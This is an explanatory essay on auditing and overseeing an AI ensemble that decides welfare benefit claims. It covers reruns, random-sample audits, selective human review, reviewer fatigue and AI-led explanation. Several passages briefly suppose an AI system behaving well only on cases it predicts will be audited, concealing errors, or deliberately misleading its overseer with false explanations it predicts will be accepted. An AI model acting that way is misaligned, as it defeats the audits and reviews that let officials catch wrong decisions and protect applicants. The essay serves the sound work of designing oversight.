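*Evaluating LLM-Generated Rules for Heart Disease Prediction* (2026) reports that standard classifiers outperform rules written by language models. But some of those classifiers, such as decision trees, are also readable, so the result is more a reason to be careful about who writes the rules than to prefer an opaque system.

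A readable rule can also expose a failure that an average hides. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026), a language model that judged credit applicants directly was right about as often as chance, and it labelled 81% of them as at risk when only half were. The alternative was a scoring sheet that a model wrote and improved over several rounds. Each line was a threshold that a credit officer could check against the applicant's report and dispute.

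Developers may even be able to make the language model itself easier to inspect. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model whose outputs divide exactly into contributions from labelled concepts and an unlabelled remainder. Its benchmark results were within about 10% of the average for similar open models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. However, the model's developers ran these tests themselves, and an official may still find a list of concepts hard to use.

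A model would still have to read the man's documents to find his savings and notice the missing payslip, because the benefits claim doesn't arrive as a table. If the model misreads a bank statement, even a perfect rule will give the wrong answer. But the official can check a short list of facts against the file. The office would also have to write down what happens when a payslip is missing, and few offices would publish a rule that treats that as proof of hidden income.

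### Running the decision again

If the office keeps the ensemble, it can learn a lot by repeating a decision with one thing changed. Suppose the man suspects that the office treats people from his neighbourhood more harshly:

1. The office copies his file and changes the postcode everywhere it appears, including the tenancy agreement and bank statements. The new postcode must have the same rent limits, or a different result could be legitimate.
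2. It runs both files 200 times each, in mixed order, with the same models and settings.
3. It compares the refusal rates.

If the ensemble refuses the original 120 times (60%) and the copy 92 times (46%), the difference is 14 points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 24, so the postcode almost certainly matters. If it refuses the copy 114 times instead, the interval runs from about −7 to 13 points, so the office can't rule out a sizeable effect and needs more runs. Software can count the decisions, so nobody has to read the texts.

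This would answer the question for one claim. To find out whether the ensemble disadvantages the neighbourhood in general, the office should use its runs on many different claims, because the postcode may matter only in borderline ones. Even then, the ensemble could infer the neighbourhood from the landlord's name. The office can test a single model in the same way, by replacing it and leaving the file unchanged.

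Reruns depend on complete records. Wang and colleagues studied failed multi-agent runs and found that 26 of the 58 hand-built traces in the Who&When benchmark ended when a content filter stopped the lead agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The benchmark's labels attributed 4 of those 25 failures to the lead agent and 21 to other agents. An office that kept only the models' messages could also mistakenly blame a model, without knowing that a filter had stopped the run.

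It therefore has to record software errors as well as the drafts, instructions and model versions that any rerun needs. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recommends tying test results to a numbered version of the whole system, and testing again after any material change to the models or the kind of cases. Retesting is expensive when suppliers replace models every few months. If an office rents its models, the one that decided the claim may also no longer exist.

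### Checking a random sample

Reruns show what influences a decision. The office has to compare the ensemble's decisions with the truth to learn how often they are wrong. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) lists this kind of checking afterwards as one of three main ways to oversee agents, along with watching them work and steering them.

An auditor picks 300 decisions at random, works out the right result for each and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives p = 0.99%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, finding no errors in n cases gives an upper limit on the error rate of about 3/n at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three.

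The limit is useful, but it still allows a lot of harm. An office that makes 100,000 decisions a year could get nearly 1,000 of them wrong without exceeding it. If a serious error affects one claim in 10,000, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including an example. To show that the rate was below one in 10,000, the office would need to check about 30,000 cases and find no such error.

Errors can also be concentrated in a small group. If 2% of applicants are self-employed, the sample will contain about six of them. Six correct decisions are compatible with an error rate of up to 39% among them, so the office should draw a separate sample for any group it is worried about. Sampling whole batches can also hide errors. If the claims in each batch are either all wrong or all right, 300 claims from ten batches provide only ten independent observations, and the upper limit on the error rate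 rises from 1% to 26%. Chatrath and colleagues likewise recommend calculating statistics by patient or customer when one has several cases.

The calculation holds only if the auditor recognises every error. If auditors notice only 40% of errors, finding none in 300 cases limits the true error rate to about 2.5%. If errors are deliberately concealed, auditors could notice almost none. Drawing the sample after the decisions keeps a system from behaving well only on the cases it predicts will be audited, but it doesn't help if the evidence in the file is false. Auditors would have to verify that evidence with the bank or the employer, and at an hour a case, 300 cases would take one person about eight weeks.

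### Sending people the doubtful cases

Instead of reviewing everything or a random sample, people can review the cases where the system seems least reliable. If the system handles a share c of cases alone and gets a share a of them right, and reviewers get a share h of the rest right, overall reliability is

R = ca + (1 − c)h

Chatrath and colleagues applied this to 16 agent systems and 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave an answer and a confidence level, and answers with confidence below a threshold went to review. The researchers chose the thresholds using half the cases and tested them on the other half. A system passed if they could be 95% confident that its reliability, including review, was at least 76%.

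Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To pass, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to people and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted its mistakes. An office that compared only their accuracy would have missed a large difference in staff time.

No people reviewed these cases, so the researchers assumed reviewers would be right 90% of the time. Sonnet 5's threshold would still pass if reviewers were right 67.7% of the time, but GPT-5.4's would need 80.5%. The review rates also depend on which thresholds are available. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the same accuracy as MiniMax-M3 and a better confidence signal, yet it needed to send 61.9% of cases to review, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3, because its nearest usable threshold gave far more reliability than the target required.

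Meeting the 76% target is also a modest achievement. With Sonnet 5, about 114 wrong answers in every 1,000 cases would go through without review, and another 30 would still be wrong after review. Selective review saves much less work when the office can tolerate few mistakes. For a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to people.

Reviewers also get tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a mathematical model, without human participants, to show that sending people more cases can make a system less safe. In an invented example, the 20 most doubtful claims contain ten errors, and a fresh reviewer catches eight. The 200 most doubtful contain 15 errors, but a reviewer who reads all 200 catches only six. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents produce more than people can review, and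 warns that this can happen unnoticed, long before anything visibly fails.

With a layered ensemble, the office could use disagreement between the drafts, as well as confidence, to choose which claims people review. The man's claim would be one of them. But models share many mistakes, so checking for disagreement would miss the claims that all seven got wrong in the same way. Having people also review a small random sample of the unanimous decisions would catch some of these.

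### Protecting the overseer's attention and skill

Reviewers may get worse at their job over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who approve one request after another stop paying attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. They also do less of the underlying work, so they lose the skill to recognise mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

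Mitchell and colleagues also warn that if developers train agents on users' approvals, a tired reviewer who accepts anything fluent teaches the agent to write fluent summaries that are easy to skim, which weakens later reviews further. They present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it.

They sort their remedies into six kinds. The examples here apply them to the benefits office.

| Kind of remedy | Example |
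|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The official records a decision before seeing the ensemble's |
| Choosing what needs approval | Software checks dates and totals, and the official handles questions of judgement |
| Monitoring the review | The office plants known errors and counts how many the official catches |
| Training | Officials decide some claims each week without AI |
| Workload | Officials take breaks and rotate between tasks |
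| Role design | The reviewer has no target for the number of claims closed |

Most of these come from earlier research on automation and on how people use computers, and Mitchell and colleagues did not test them on people who supervise agents. Mitchell and colleagues describe two ideas as new: tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and checking whether an agent's style changes as its reviewers tire.

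Friction has some experimental support. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that making people think before they accepted an AI's advice reduced overreliance, but participants liked the most effective designs least. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed more hidden faults after seeing their own results. That supports telling officials which planted errors they missed. Evidence about fatigue and skill over months is harder to find, because most studies are short laboratory experiments. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of interface design, is an exception.

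Planted errors would also let an office replace the assumed 90% in the READY calculation with a measurement, but a precise one would take many planted errors. If an official misses six out of 20, the estimated miss rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% to 54%. The result applies only to the kind of error the office planted, and the office must make sure that no planted refusal reaches an applicant. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance. Officials may also learn to do well on the measure without reviewing any better.

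One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan. They partly accept another objection, that better tools would solve the problem, but a better screen can't help an official who has too many claims to decide in a day.

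### Letting the model teach

Most of these remedies help people oversee a system they don't understand. A Google DeepMind proposal, *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025), aims to improve their understanding through conversation. It defines agentic interpretability as a dialogue in which a model works out what a person knows and uses this to help the person understand the model. The model should offer explanations without waiting for the right question, as a good teacher does.

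In the benefits office, the model might detect that the official always asks about savings and never about missing documents. It could show two claims that differ only in the payslip, prompt the official to predict both decisions, and discuss any wrong predictions. Over several weeks, the official might learn more about how the ensemble tends to decide than from reading a thousand separate letters.

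The examples in the proposal are hypothetical, and the idea is hard to test because each conversation depends on the person. Two officials may also form different beliefs and have no common document to check. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary at the end of each conversation.

A more serious problem is that the teacher may mislead the official. A model that can track what the official understands can also predict which false explanation the official would accept. It could also mislead unintentionally, by confabulating a course that is consistent but wrong. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues concede that the method may miss important behaviour in deceptive models and that direct inspection may suit high-stakes uses better. They also suggest combining the two by changing a model's internal activity while it explains what is happening, which would make a false story harder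 to maintain.

An office without access to the models' internals could still test the lessons by asking the official, after each lesson, to predict how the models will handle new claims. If the official's predictions don't improve, the lessons are not working, however clear they seem. Good predictions would help the official anticipate the next bad refusal, though they would not prove that every explanation was true.

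### Appeal and reversal

A man whose claim is refused can send in his payslip and ask for a new decision without knowing how the ensemble works. The person who hears the appeal should decide from the file before reading the refusal letter, because the letter could influence the result. If he qualifies, the office should pay him from the date of his original claim. Where a delay could cost someone their home, the office may need to pay while the appeal is still open and accept that it will not recover some of that money.

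Appeals are a poor substitute for finding errors in advance. If the office wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them appeal and 80 win, then 920 wrong refusals remain. People the office wrongly pays have no reason to appeal. After a successful appeal, the office can search its records for other claims with the same fault. If it finds 50 more people refused over a missing payslip, it can reopen their claims without waiting for them to appeal.

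### Decisions that machines should not make

Some people would keep certain decisions away from such systems entirely. The case is strongest where a mistake can't be undone, or where the decision depends on judging someone's honesty. An inference of hidden income is close to an accusation, and the man should be able to answer it before anyone acts on it. Under Green's proposal, the office would first have to justify using an algorithm at all. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) is less restrictive and, like Rudin's earlier argument, would allow automation with interpretable models.

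Those who take the opposing view point out that people are opaque too. Nobody can inspect an official's brain, and the reasons officials give may be as unreliable as a model's. We still trust surgeons and judges because of their training, their record and the possibility of correcting them. If an ensemble wrongly refuses 1% of claims and officials wrongly refuse 3%, insisting on the officials would harm more applicants. A familiar example is a patient's choice between an accurate robot surgeon that nobody understands and a less accurate human one. *Interpretable Machine Learning* argues that building an interpretable robot would remove the need to choose, though an interpretable system may not yet exist for work that depends on reading free text.

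Judging by results seems right, but an office has to know the results, and its audits have the limits described above. A fault in the ensemble can also affect every claim of the same kind on the same day, whereas a prejudiced official affects only the claims on one desk, and a colleague may decide the next claim differently. But the office can test the ensemble by giving it the man's file 400 times with two postcodes, which wouldn't work with an official, who would remember the file after the first reading.
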